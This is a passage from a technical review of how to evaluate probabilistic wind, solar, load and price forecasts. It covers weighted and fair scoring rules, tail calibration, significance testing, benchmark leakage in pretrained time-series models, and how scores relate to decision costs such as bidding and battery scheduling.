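The remedy is to keep every case and put the weight on output levels instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where w(x) is never negative and the evaluator fixes it in advance. Setting w(x) to 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it adds up the Brier scores for all levels above t. The score stays proper because each of these Brier scores is proper. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation it puts the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last.

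For scenarios there is a simpler form, which *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* extends to trajectories:

twCRPS(F, y) = E|v(X) − v(y)| − ½ E|v(X) − v(X′)|.

For peaks, v(x) = max(x, t), which raises every value below the threshold t to t. For low output, v(x) = min(x, t). With a threshold of 50 MW, the peak function changes the earlier forecast of 20, 40 and 60 MW to 50, 50 and 60 MW. If the farm produces 50 MW or less, the average distance to the outcome is 3.33 MW and the deduction for spread is 2.22 MW, so the score is 1.11 MW. This penalty for a false alarm is the same whether the farm produces 10 or 50 MW.

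The multivariate versions apply the same transformation to whole trajectories:

twES(F, y) = E‖v(X) − v(y)‖ − ½ E‖v(X) − v(X′)‖,

twVS_p(F, y) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij ( |v(y)_i − v(y)_j|^p − E|v(X)_i − v(X)_j|^p )².

In the two-hour example, suppose output above 30 MW poses no risk, so v replaces 80 MW with 30 MW. If the farm produces 20 MW in both hours, the weighted energy score is 3.5 MW for set A, which includes a two-hour calm spell, and 6.5 MW for set B, which does not. The function v can also depend on the whole trajectory, for example by leaving every 48-hour calm spell unchanged and replacing all other trajectories with one fixed trajectory.

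The choice of score can reverse a ranking of forecasting models. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI weather models with a leading physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*. When they scored only observed records, the physics-based model tended to do best, but the AI models were generally better under weighted scores. The AI models predicted records too rarely and lost points mostly for misses, while the physics-based model lost points mostly for false alarms.

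However, a weighted score is not necessarily neutral for point forecasts. One of their measures, a weighted squared error, penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss when forecast and outcome are equally far on either side of the threshold. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes another, which converts each point forecast into a recalibrated distribution and then applies the threshold-weighted CRPS. It therefore measures how informative a forecast could be after correction. Biegert and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to miscalibration, so the ranking may be quite different for someone who uses the uncorrected forecasts.

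### Fewer informative cases

Weighting a score towards extremes does not increase the number of extreme events in the data. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster's CRPS was 19% lower than the unconditional forecaster's, but its threshold-weighted CRPS was only about 5% lower. Lerch and colleagues also tested how often weighted scores identified the better of two forecasts, and found little or no gain in power over ordinary scores.

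A very high threshold can give the worse forecast the better score. If no outcome in the test exceeds t, the score reduces to ∫ (1 − F(x))² dx above t, and the forecast that gave extremes the lowest probability scores best. If the chance of exceeding t is 1% per day, 37% of tests with 100 independent days will contain no such outcome. When Lerch and colleagues drew 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, tests favoured the forecast with too light a tail more often as the threshold rose. A moderate threshold, or one shared by several sites, gives more outcomes above the threshold.

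The same shortage of data affects training. Wessel and colleagues trained their wind speed models on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which improved that score by about 0.8% at the 80th percentile and 1.3% at the 90th. At the 90th percentile, this training worsened the ordinary CRPS by about 3 to 4%, depending on the distribution. Training on single stations brought little benefit. Combining the ordinary CRPS with a heavily weighted tail term kept much of the gain and roughly halved the worsening in the ordinary CRPS. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) takes a similar approach, with an adjustable weight that still counts lower wind speeds.

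### Calibration in the tail

For any proper score, weighted or not, a forecast can get the tail wrong and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) therefore check the tail directly, in two parts.

The occurrence ratio divides the number of times the outcome exceeded a threshold t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. If a year of load forecasts implies ten days above 100 MW and there are 18, the ratio is 1.8, so the forecasts understate the risk. The other part concerns severity. For each outcome above t, the evaluator calculates

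u = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the PIT within the forecast's own tail. If a forecast gives a 10% chance of load above 100 MW and a 2% chance of load above 110 MW, a load of 110 MW has u = (0.98 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.8. These values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and too many near 1 mean that the tail is too light. Although this part uses only extreme outcomes, it compares them with the forecast distribution given that an extreme occurs, so it avoids the bias in the ordinary PIT. It ignores how often the forecaster predicted an extreme, so evaluators need the occurrence ratio as well.

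Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 day-ahead rainfall forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections of the same weather ensemble, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which has a more flexible tail. An evaluator using only the CRPS would have chosen the logistic version, whose score was only about 1% better, but its tail was much too light for heavy rain. The generalised extreme value version was far better calibrated for extremes.

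Wessel and colleagues found that training wind forecasts on the threshold-weighted CRPS clearly improved tail calibration well above the 90th percentile. Calibration for extremes generally improved even when there were too few stations to improve the score. A climatological forecast can also pass tail calibration checks, so evaluators should repeat them for groups of days with different weather forecasts.

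## Making a fair comparison

Good forecasts of the same quantity often differ by only a few percent in average score. The number of scenarios, the choice of test hours and the data available to each forecaster can change a score by as much, so an evaluator has to make these the same for all forecasts before attributing a difference in score to skill.

### The number of scenarios

The forecast of 20, 40 and 60 MW had a CRPS of 7.78 MW when the farm produced 50 MW. That calculation treats the three scenarios as the entire forecast. If they are random draws from an underlying distribution, it understates that distribution's spread, because three of the nine ordered pairs compare a scenario with itself. The fair CRPS leaves those pairs out:

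fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ_i |x_i − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|.

The six remaining distances average 26.67 MW, so the deduction for spread rises from 8.89 to 13.33 MW and the score falls to 3.33 MW.

On average, the usual estimate exceeds the underlying distribution's CRPS by E|X − X′|/(2M). For a calibrated forecast, this excess equals the CRPS divided by M, which is 10% of the CRPS for ten scenarios and 2% for 50. The scores of two equally good forecasters would therefore differ by about 8% if one issued ten scenarios and the other 50. The energy score has the same bias and the same remedy. *Ensemble forecasts*, a page in the documentation of the Python package scoringrules, also gives a fair variogram score, and *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a correction for the logarithmic score of normal distributions.

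Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* shows that the usual estimate also rewards overconfidence. Suppose output follows a bell curve and a forecaster must issue random draws from a bell curve she chooses. With four draws, she gets the best expected score by using 63% of the true standard deviation, and with eight draws, 79%. Under the fair score, she does best in expectation by using the true standard deviation, for any number of draws above one. The effect can be small in practice. For two seasonal rainfall forecasts, the fair scores were about 5% lower than the usual ones and the ranking stayed the same.

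The usual estimate is right when the user will act on exactly these scenarios. A scheduling program given ten scenarios uses only those ten, not the distribution behind them, so gaps between them can lead to bad decisions. For this reason, scoringrules uses the usual estimate by default. It also suits scenarios that a forecaster has deliberately placed at the quantile levels (i − ½)/M. The fair version is right for comparing forecasting methods that could each supply more scenarios.

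The fair CRPS requires ensemble members to be independent draws, and many forecasts break this condition. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studied corrections that adjust each member using the mean of all members, which makes the members depend on each other. If ten members are already reliable, and the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather have equal variance, then by Roberts's formula the correction with the best fair CRPS increases the members' deviations from their mean by 23%, which makes the ensemble too wide.

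Researchers have dealt with dependent members in different ways. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learned weather ensemble, keeps the usual estimate because its members reuse a limited set of starting conditions. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares 200 dependent members with a ten-member ensemble by replacing the 200 with ten of their quantiles. This still favours the larger ensemble. For a bell curve, ten evenly spaced quantiles score less than 1% worse than the full distribution, while ten random draws score 10% worse.

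The fair CRPS has another weakness, which matters mainly in training. If all scenarios but one equal the outcome, the score is zero, the same as for a perfect forecast, no matter where the last scenario lies. For example, scenarios of 50, 50 and 500 MW would score zero for an outcome of 50 MW. Lang and colleagues therefore trained their baseline model on a blend of 95% fair and 5% usual CRPS.

### Weighted and reduced scenario sets

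When scenarios have unequal probabilities p_i, both terms of the score need them:

CRPS = Σ_i p_i |x_i − y| − ½ Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j |x_i − x_j|.

If the scenarios of 20, 40 and 60 MW have probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, the score for an outcome of 50 MW is 12 − 3.6 = 8.4 MW. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* also scores its recalibrated distributions as weighted ensembles.

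Unequal probabilities often come from scenario reduction. An optimisation program may be too slow with thousands of scenarios, so the user replaces them with a few representative ones. A common criterion is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one set into the other. *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction* (2020) proposes the energy distance instead. It equals twice the expected rise in the energy score from issuing the reduced set instead of the full one, when the outcome is drawn from the full set. A set reduced by this criterion therefore has an advantage if the evaluator also uses the energy score.

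Reducing a scenario set can destroy its dependence structure. The forecaster who treats the two hours as independent has four scenarios. If only two are kept and each hour's distribution is preserved, the result is either set A or set B, the two extremes of dependence. If the hours are in fact independent, either choice raises the expected energy score from 25.6 to 30.0 MW. An evaluator should score the full set to judge the forecaster and the reduced set to judge what the optimiser receives. The fair correction does not apply to the reduced set, because an algorithm selected its scenarios instead of drawing them at random.

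### The Diebold–Mariano test

A lower average score may be luck. The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasters, A and B, in four steps:

1. For each test day i, average each forecaster's score over the same hours and take the difference d_i = S_A,i − S_B,i. A negative value favours A.
2. Average the differences over all n days to get d̄.
3. Estimate the long-run variance V = γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + … + w_Kγ_K). Here γ₀ is the variance of the daily differences, γ_k is the covariance between differences k days apart, and the weights w_k shrink as k grows.
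4. Calculate d̄/√(V/n). If the forecasters are equally good, this statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose A's CRPS is 0.10 MW lower on average over 365 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 MW. If the days are independent, the statistic is −2.39, which is significant. But a forecaster who handles a storm badly often does so for several days. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.4 and fades geometrically as days get further apart, V is 2.3 times as large and the statistic is only −1.56. The year then contains as much information as 156 independent days. Ziel and Berk use only γ₀ in their version of the test, which is right for independent outcomes such as those in their simulations.

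The standard test also assumes that the expected difference and the covariances stay the same over the test period. A growing training set can violate this assumption because the model may keep improving. Ziel and Berk advise using a rolling training window of fixed length instead.

When forecasts overlap, each additional score adds little information. ChandraMohan (2026), in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, issued load forecasts every hour and scored 48,006 of them. A complete test window has 840 forecasts but only about five independent week-long blocks. ChandraMohan therefore used a block bootstrap, which resamples whole blocks of hours and recalculates the average difference each time. A result counted as clear only if the one-week and two-week blocks gave results that agreed.

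A non-significant result does not show that two forecasters are equally good. As with the tests of trajectory scores, the sample may be too small to detect a difference.

### Comparing many models

Comparing ten models in pairs takes 45 tests. If all ten were equally good, testing at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences on average, and repeating the tests for every hour or site would produce more.

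*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) replaces tables of separate tests with confidence bands that should contain all the true skill scores at once. The method resamples blocks of days, keeping all the scores from a day together, and recalculates every skill score. Half the width of each interval is the skill score's standard deviation across the resamples, times a multiplier. The multiplier is 1.96 for a single 95% interval. The Bonferroni correction raises it to 3.08 for 24 hourly skill scores and to only 4.06 for 1,000, so the bands remain usable in large studies.

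A second type of band, sup-t, is narrower than the Bonferroni band because it also uses the correlations between the skill scores. But when scores depend on each other over time, variance estimates tend to be too low, which makes both types too narrow. Pohle and colleagues therefore recommend the wider Bonferroni bands for time series. In their example with economic forecasts, allowing for dependence over time roughly doubled the width of the ordinary intervals, and the simultaneous bands were considerably wider still.

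Intervals for skill also show whether an improvement is large enough to matter, which a p-value does not. But they cannot correct for models that a researcher tried and left out. Someone who tests 30 versions of a model and reports the best will overstate its skill unless they choose the version using earlier data.

### Data choices that change rankings

An evaluator of solar forecasts should use the sun's position to exclude night hours. Excluding all hours with zero output would also remove daytime hours when snow covered the panels, which are probably among the hardest to forecast. Because night hours lower the average score, a published score is hard to interpret unless the rule for excluding them is stated.

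**Growing capacity.** Suppose a region's solar capacity doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 MW halfway through a test. Forecaster A's average error is 4% of current capacity in the first half and 6% in the second, while B's is 6% and then 4.8%. Over the whole test, A has the lower average error as a percentage of current capacity, at 5.0% against 5.4%. B has the lower average error in megawatts, at 78 MW against 80 MW, because each percentage point is twice as many megawatts in the second half. As with sites of different capacity, the right unit depends on the purpose of the comparison. Dividing all the errors by the final capacity is misleading because it halves the percentage errors for the first half.

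If a grid operator curtails a 100 MW wind farm to 30 MW when the wind would allow 80 MW, a correct forecast of available power appears to be wrong by 50 MW. The evaluator can replace the measurement with an estimate of available power or exclude the hour, but curtailment happens mostly in strong wind, so excluding curtailed hours removes many of the windiest ones. A trader who pays for undelivered energy may want a forecast of actual deliveries, in which case the curtailed hours belong in the test. All forecasters should receive the same notices of planned outages.

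**Estimated solar output.** Grid operators rarely measure every rooftop panel, so the "observed" solar output is often an estimate. Errors in the estimate make good forecasts look overconfident. If a correct forecast has a standard deviation of 10 MW and the estimate adds an independent error of 5 MW, the forecast's 80% interval covers only 75% of the recorded values. An estimate based on the same satellite or weather data as one of the forecasts may also favour that forecast.

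Load figures can change for weeks as meter readings arrive. An evaluation should score all forecasts against the same final figures, but the forecasters' models should receive only the preliminary figures that existed when each forecast was issued.

**Issue time.** Every input should have been available when the forecast was issued. Kley-Holsteg (2026), in *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, predicts prices in the German day-ahead auction using wind and solar forecasts published after the auction closes at noon. Kley-Holsteg acknowledges the inconsistency and accepts it because these forecasts strongly affect prices and practitioners can buy similar ones. This is reasonable, but the test would be stronger if it used the forecasts that practitioners can buy. Using measured weather in place of a weather forecast is a more serious breach, because no forecaster can have the measurements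 in advance.

### Shared benchmarks and leakage

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014) gave researchers a common test for probabilistic forecasts, with separate tracks for load, electricity prices, wind and solar output. Entrants submitted 99 quantiles for each hour, and the organisers ranked them by pinball loss. Later researchers can compare their results directly with published ones by using the same data and score. But the competition scored each hour separately, with equal weight, so its rankings don't measure whether a method's trajectories are realistic.

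A public benchmark also becomes less useful over time. Researchers keep the methods that do well on it, and its outcomes may enter the training data of new models. Pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models, learn from a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) distinguish direct leakage, in which the test series was in that collection, from indirect leakage, in which closely related series were. Including a neighbouring wind farm's record from the same days would be indirect leakage.

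Machine-learned weather models also introduce indirect leakage. Lang and colleagues trained theirs on the weather from 1979 to 2020 and tested it on 2022. Using such a model's forecasts in the GEFCom2014 wind task would be unfair to older methods, because the model was trained on the weather of the days being forecast.

Direct leakage has affected published energy studies. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found a paper that tested models on a well-known electricity dataset after all of them had been trained on it. In another benchmark, some models had been trained on three test datasets, and their squared errors were reportedly 47% to 184% lower than those of the best other models. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so these percentages presumably use the lower error as the base. Some of the gap may reflect better models.

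Yang and colleagues measured the effect more directly, using daily rainfall records. They compared 299 periods from gauges in the training data of Chronos, a family of pretrained models, with 300 from nearby gauges that were not. The periods in the training data were harder to forecast. After adjusting for this difference, they put an upper limit of about 5% on the advantage from having trained on a period, measured by Chronos's own training loss. When they planted exact copies of series in training data, five of six models showed a detectable benefit after 8 to 80 exposures. They estimated that Chronos had trained on each day of the rainfall records only about once. A popular load series that appears in several public archives might be repeated more often, so the 5% limit may not hold for it.

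Live competitions, such as one in 2024 on forecasting and trading wind and solar output, rule out leakage because entrants submit forecasts before the outcomes exist. But they usually last only a few months, and nobody can rerun them with a different model under the same conditions.

### Recent tests of pretrained models

ChandraMohan tested two pretrained models, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, on eight hourly load series from four public collections, using only past load as input. The study compared them with two references. The first was weekly persistence, which repeats the previous week. The second was the simple rule that performed best on an earlier validation period, chosen from several that included daily persistence and a blend of daily and weekly persistence. Each forecast length had 30 cases.

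| Forecast | Model | Median gain over weekly persistence | Median gain over selected rule | Clear wins over weekly persistence | Clear wins over selected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day ahead | Chronos-Bolt | 36.1% | 18.4% | 23 | 22 |
| Day ahead | Chronos-2 | 39.0% | 23.4% | 23 | 24 |
| Week ahead | Chronos-Bolt | 17.3% | 11.9% | 21 | 14 |
| Week ahead | Chronos-2 | 18.7% | 15.3% | 18 | 15 |

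The day-ahead gains shrink by 40% or more when the same forecasts are compared with the better reference. In one zone of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, Chronos-Bolt's week-ahead gain fell from 41.0% to 10.5%. These gains are in the absolute error of the median forecast, which doesn't measure calibration. The models' training data may also have included some of the series. Chronos beat two locally trained models in most cases, but those models were weak competition because they usually lost to the simple rule too.

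*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports that Chronos-Bolt's day-ahead forecasts had a CRPS of 2.25% of nominal capacity for solar, 2.02% for wind and 1.72% for load. TimesFM, another pretrained model, scored 2.53%, 2.13% and 1.74%. Chronos-Bolt's CRPS was 11% lower for solar but only about 1% lower for load, a difference that would need a significance test. The scores are for "seen" sites, so they do not show how well the models would do at a new wind farm.

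Better inputs can change how models rank. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) compared four pretrained models with four trained from scratch, for day-ahead load. Chronos-2, a pretrained model, was the best overall, both with and without further training, but TimesNet, which was trained from scratch, was more robust when inputs such as weather forecasts were very uncertain. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that pretrained models matched or beat ARIMA, a classical statistical model, and simple baselines, with the largest gains on strongly seasonal series. ARIMA and persistence are undemanding benchmarks for load, because weather and calendar data are so informative. Many pretrained models cannot use such data fully. Of the 26 models Kaas and colleagues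 considered for their peak-load study, only six had public weights, gave probabilistic forecasts and accepted additional inputs.

Pohle and colleagues compared weather forecasts from the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble with those from Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model. Pangu-Weather produces a single forecast, which they turned into a distribution using a statistical method. Over Europe in 2022, Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts scored significantly better up to about 100 hours ahead, and the physics-based ensemble was more accurate beyond 150 hours. Temperature affects load, but this result does not show that load forecasts would improve. Better wind speed forecasts are even weaker evidence of better wind power forecasts, because they add nothing in hours when the turbines would run at full power under either forecast.

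### A protocol for a defensible evaluation

1. Before the test, write down the user, the target quantity, the issue time, the scores and their weights, and the rules for night, curtailment and missing data.
2. Archive every input with its publication time, and give the models only what existed at the issue time.
3. Test on at least a full year that begins after the last training date of every model involved, including the weather model. If this is impossible, state which data may have leaked.
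4. Include climatology, the best simple rule from a validation period, and a well-tuned model with local weather and calendar data.
5. Score all forecasters on the same hours. Fill a missing forecast with the reference forecast, so that nobody gains by skipping difficult days.
6. Ask for the same number of scenarios from everyone. Use the fair score to compare methods that draw scenarios independently, and the usual score for the sets that users will receive.
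7. Report coverage and sharpness by hour and season, the CRPS, and at least one trajectory score if the decision spans several hours or sites.
8. Give confidence intervals for skill from a block bootstrap, widened for the number of comparisons.
9. Publish the forecasts and the daily scores, so that others can apply a different score or reference without rerunning the models.

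## From forecast to decision: when a better score should pay

A better forecast saves money only if it leads someone to a better decision. The simplest case is a wind farm owner who has to choose one quantity for each hour of the next day, because a score already introduced measures the cost of a bad forecast.

### The wind producer's bid

The owner sells q MWh for an hour tomorrow and then delivers y MWh. Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis (2006), in *On the Quality and Value of Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Generation*, write her revenue as the market price times the energy she delivers, minus a cost for the imbalance. If the farm is too small to move prices, her bid affects only the imbalance cost. Suppose that each MWh of surplus costs her £10 and each MWh of shortfall £30. The cost is then

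- 10(y − q) when y is at or above q,
- 30(q − y) when y is below q.

Raising the bid by 1 MWh saves £10 if output exceeds the bid and costs £30 if it does not. Under a forecast distribution F, the expected saving equals the expected cost when 10(1 − F(q)) = 30F(q), or F(q) = 0.25, so her best bid is the 25% quantile. In general, the best quantile level is the surplus cost divided by the sum of the surplus and shortfall costs. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

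The imbalance cost is 40 times the pinball loss at the 25% level, since 40 × 0.25 = £10 and 40 × 0.75 = £30.

Suppose output is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 MWh. Bidding the 25% quantile, 25 MWh, costs £375 on average, while bidding the mean, 50 MWh, costs £500. The cheaper bid produces more imbalance on average, 31.25 MWh compared with 25 MWh, but most of it is surplus, which costs less per MWh than a shortfall. Choosing the bid with the smaller average imbalance would therefore cost more.

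The right quantile can change greatly with market conditions. In Pinson and colleagues' data for the Netherlands in 2002, surplus cost an average of €16.22 per MWh in the first quarter and shortfall only €0.33, so the newsvendor formula gives the 98% quantile. In the third quarter the costs were €8.51 and €8.22, which gives the 51% quantile. An owner does not know these costs when she bids, but she can use their averages if the costs are unrelated to her output. If many wind farms fall short together and drive up the price of shortfall, that price is highest when she is short too, so she should bid below the quantile given by the average costs.

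### What the CRPS averages over

Other owners face different penalties, so they need different quantiles. Suppose the surplus and shortfall costs in a group of owners always add up to £40 per MWh, and every split between the two is equally common. The group's average cost is then 40 times the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, and that averaged loss is half the CRPS. Lowering the CRPS by 1 MWh therefore saves an average of £20 per owner per hour. Any single owner may save more than that or lose money.

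The table compares two forecasts at three quantile levels. (Forecasts A and B here have nothing to do with scenario sets A and B.)

| Quantile level | Cost of surplus and shortfall | Pinball loss, A | Pinball loss, B | Hourly cost, A | Hourly cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £4, £36 | 2.0 MWh | 1.2 MWh | £80 | £48 |
| 50% | £20, £20 | 5.0 MWh | 6.0 MWh | £200 | £240 |
| 90% | £36, £4 | 1.5 MWh | 2.0 MWh | £60 | £80 |
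| Average | | 2.83 MWh | 3.07 MWh | £113 | £123 |

Forecast A is better on average, but an owner who needs the 10% quantile saves £32 an hour by using forecast B. Forecast B would also be better on average if slightly more than 48% of owners needed the 10% quantile and the rest were split evenly between the other two levels. An evaluator who knows the users can weight the levels to match their needs, and the score stays proper.

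### Every decision problem yields a proper score

The link between cost and score extends far beyond the newsvendor problem. Let L(a, y) be the cost of action a when the outcome is y. The action can be a bid, a list of power plants to switch on or a battery schedule. Let a_F be the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast F, and charge the forecaster what that action turns out to cost:

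S(F, y) = L(a_F, y).

If outcomes follow the distribution G, then

S(F, G) = E_G L(a_F, Y) ≥ E_G L(a_G, Y) = S(G, G),

because a_G is by definition the cheapest action on average under G. The score is therefore proper. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give this proof and conclude that virtually any decision problem has a proper score attached to it. The entropy of the new score is the lowest expected cost that anyone who knows G can achieve, as *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* shows. Its divergence is the extra cost of acting on F instead.

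Conversely, *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that every proper score comes from some decision problem, though it may be an artificial one in which the action is to name a distribution and the loss is the score. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) instead derives a score from an allocation problem that matters to the people using the forecasts. A grid operator who has to divide a fixed amount of reserve among several regions could derive a score in the same way.

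The proof assumes that the user takes the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast, and that the evaluator judges the outcome by that same cost. Both assumptions are easy to overlook.

Scores built this way are usually not strictly proper, because different forecasts can lead to the same action. The wind farm's owner bids 25 MWh if the forecaster is certain that it will produce 25 MWh, but also if the forecaster thinks every value from 0 to 100 MWh is equally likely. The two forecasts therefore cost her the same in every hour, although if the second is right, the expected CRPS is 31.3 MWh for the first and 16.7 MWh for the second. Their costs can differ when the penalties change. If surplus and shortfall both cost £20 per MWh, the correct forecast leads her to bid 50 MWh and pay £500 on average, while the overconfident one still leads her to bid 25 MWh and pay £625.

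Yes-or-no decisions use even less of the forecast. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, apply the construction to the improper score |p − y|, under which a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% does best by reporting 100%. The evaluator now makes that adjustment instead, replacing any probability of at least one half with 1 and any lower one with 0. The resulting score only counts how often the outcome forecast as more likely did not happen. It is proper because the forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating, but reports of 51% and 99% now get the same score.

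### Murphy diagrams

Evaluators often do not know what costs forecast users face. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, propose a plot that shows which users would prefer which forecast.

Suppose a grid operator can leave a power plant off if wind output will exceed a threshold of θ MW. Leaving it off when the wind falls short costs £30, and running it needlessly costs £10. By the same reasoning as for the bid, the operator should leave it off when the 25% quantile is above θ. Divided by 40, the cost of acting on a forecast quantile x when output is y is

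- 0.75 if y ≤ θ < x,
- 0.25 if x ≤ θ < y,
- 0 otherwise.

Ehm and colleagues call this an elementary score. They prove that, under mild conditions, every score that rewards an honest 25% quantile is a weighted average of elementary scores over different thresholds. Pinball loss gives all thresholds the same weight. A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score as a curve against the threshold θ. The area under each curve is that forecaster's mean pinball loss.

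For example, a wind farm produced 40 MW in one hour and 80 MW in another. A bold forecaster gave 25% quantiles of 60 and 70 MW for these hours, and a cautious one gave 30 and 50 MW. Their curves have the following heights.

| Threshold θ | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 MW | 0 | 0.125 |
| 40 to 50 MW | 0.375 | 0 |
| 50 to 60 MW | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 60 to 70 MW | 0 | 0.125 |
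| 70 to 80 MW | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The cautious forecaster has the lower pinball loss, 5.0 MW compared with 8.75 MW. But an operator with a threshold of 65 MW who uses the cautious forecaster's quantiles runs the plant needlessly in one of the two hours, and would make no mistakes with the bold forecaster's.

If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, everyone who needs that quantile can choose that forecast without revealing their threshold. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. In theory, a forecaster who knows everything another knows and more will dominate under every proper score, not just for one quantile, if both use their information perfectly. Ehm and colleagues add that real forecasters hardly ever do, so curves can cross. Some crossings are also due to chance. For mean wind speed forecasts at the Stateline wind energy centre, they plot the difference between two curves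 with a 95% confidence band. The band applies to each threshold separately, so it is weak evidence of a difference if the band excludes zero over only a narrow range of thresholds.

A Murphy diagram covers one quantile level, so comparing forecasts A and B fully would take three. For the probability of an event such as a ramp, one diagram is enough. Its horizontal axis shows the cost–loss ratio C/L, where C is the cost of a precaution and L is the loss it prevents. Taking the precaution pays when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. The Brier score weights all ratios from 0 to 1 equally. When a cheap precaution guards against a very expensive failure, the relevant ratios may all be below 0.05, and most of the Brier score then comes from ratios that no user has.

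### The least forecast a decision needs

A forecast of the full joint distribution takes a lot of work to produce and is slow to optimise over, so it helps to know when a simpler forecast is enough. Beykirch, Janke and Steinke (2022), in *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets*, determine this for the operator of a local system that may contain a power plant, wind or solar generation, storage and customers. The operator trades a day ahead and pays for imbalances. The market price and the net load, which they call residual demand, are uncertain. They formulate each case as a two-stage stochastic program, in which the operator fixes the trade first and runs the plant and the storage once the outcome is known.

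Whether a better forecast score should lower costs depends on how the uncertain quantity enters the cost. If an operator buys a fixed amount at an uncertain price, the average bill is that amount times the average price. But surplus and shortfall in residual demand have different costs, so the average cost depends on more than average residual demand.

| Problem | Traded amount fixed in advance | Traded amount depends on the price |
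|---|---|---|
| Residual demand known, no start-up costs or storage | Expected prices | No forecast |
| Residual demand known, plant with start-up costs | Expected prices | Joint distribution of prices in adjacent hours |
| Residual demand uncertain, no start-up costs or storage | Expected prices, marginal distributions of residual demand | Joint distribution of price and residual demand in each hour |
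| Residual demand uncertain, plant with start-up costs | Expected prices, joint distribution of residual demand in adjacent hours | Joint distribution of both in adjacent hours |
| Residual demand uncertain, storage | Expected prices, full joint distribution of residual demand | Full joint distribution of both |

A flexible plant that offers its power at fuel cost needs no forecast, because the market runs it whenever the price is high enough. A battery that only buys and sells at market prices, on a schedule fixed in advance, needs just the expected prices. All of this assumes an operator who cares only about average cost.

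The result for start-up costs holds when a plant's on/off state in each hour depends only on that hour's price or residual demand, as Beykirch and colleagues assume. A start then involves only two neighbouring hours. But operators sometimes keep a plant idling through a quiet hour to avoid a restart. If a restart costs £500 and idling costs £200 an hour, the right choice in hour 2 depends on whether the plant was needed in hour 1 and will be needed in hour 3. The expected cost then depends on all three hours jointly, and longer gaps involve more hours.

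Their experiment could not reveal this because it covered only two hours. It does show that a forecast that is necessary in theory can be worth little in practice. They optimised price-dependent bids for a plant and varied the share of start-up costs in its total cost. With no start-up costs, bids based on the price distribution earned no more than bids based on expected prices alone. The gain grew with the share of start-up costs, but the joint distribution was clearly better than two separate ones only when the prices were very strongly correlated.

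Beykirch (2025), in *On the Value of Probabilistic Forecasts for the Stochastic Optimization*, reports a similar result for a university campus, where using demand distributions improved the schedule but joint distributions did no better than hourly ones. Of the scores tested in two synthetic cases, the CRPS was often the best indicator of performance, though this depended heavily on the case and its parameters.

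### Sets A and B with a battery

Scenario sets A and B make the storage result easy to check. The 100 MW wind farm produces either 20 or 80 MWh in each of two hours. Its output is the same in both hours under set A, while under set B it produces 20 MWh in one hour and 80 MWh in the other. The owner sells a fixed amount for each hour, with the penalties of £10 and £30.

Without a battery, she sells the 25% quantile in each hour, which is 20 MWh under both sets. She pays £600 on average for the surplus, whichever set is true. She therefore needs only the marginal distributions, as the classification predicts.

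With the half-full 60 MWh battery, which must be half full again at the end, she can keep a promise of 50 MWh in each hour under set B, as before. Under set A, the battery cannot change the total of 40 or 160 MWh, so selling 20 MWh in each hour is still an optimal choice.

| | Set A is true | Set B is true |
|---|---|---|
| She acts on set A and sells 20 and 20 MWh | £600 | £600 |
| She acts on set B and sells 50 and 50 MWh | £1,200 | £0 |

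The wrong dependence structure costs her £600 on average in either case, although both sets have the same CRPS in every hour. She would have detected the problem with an energy or variogram score, but could not have calculated the loss from either.

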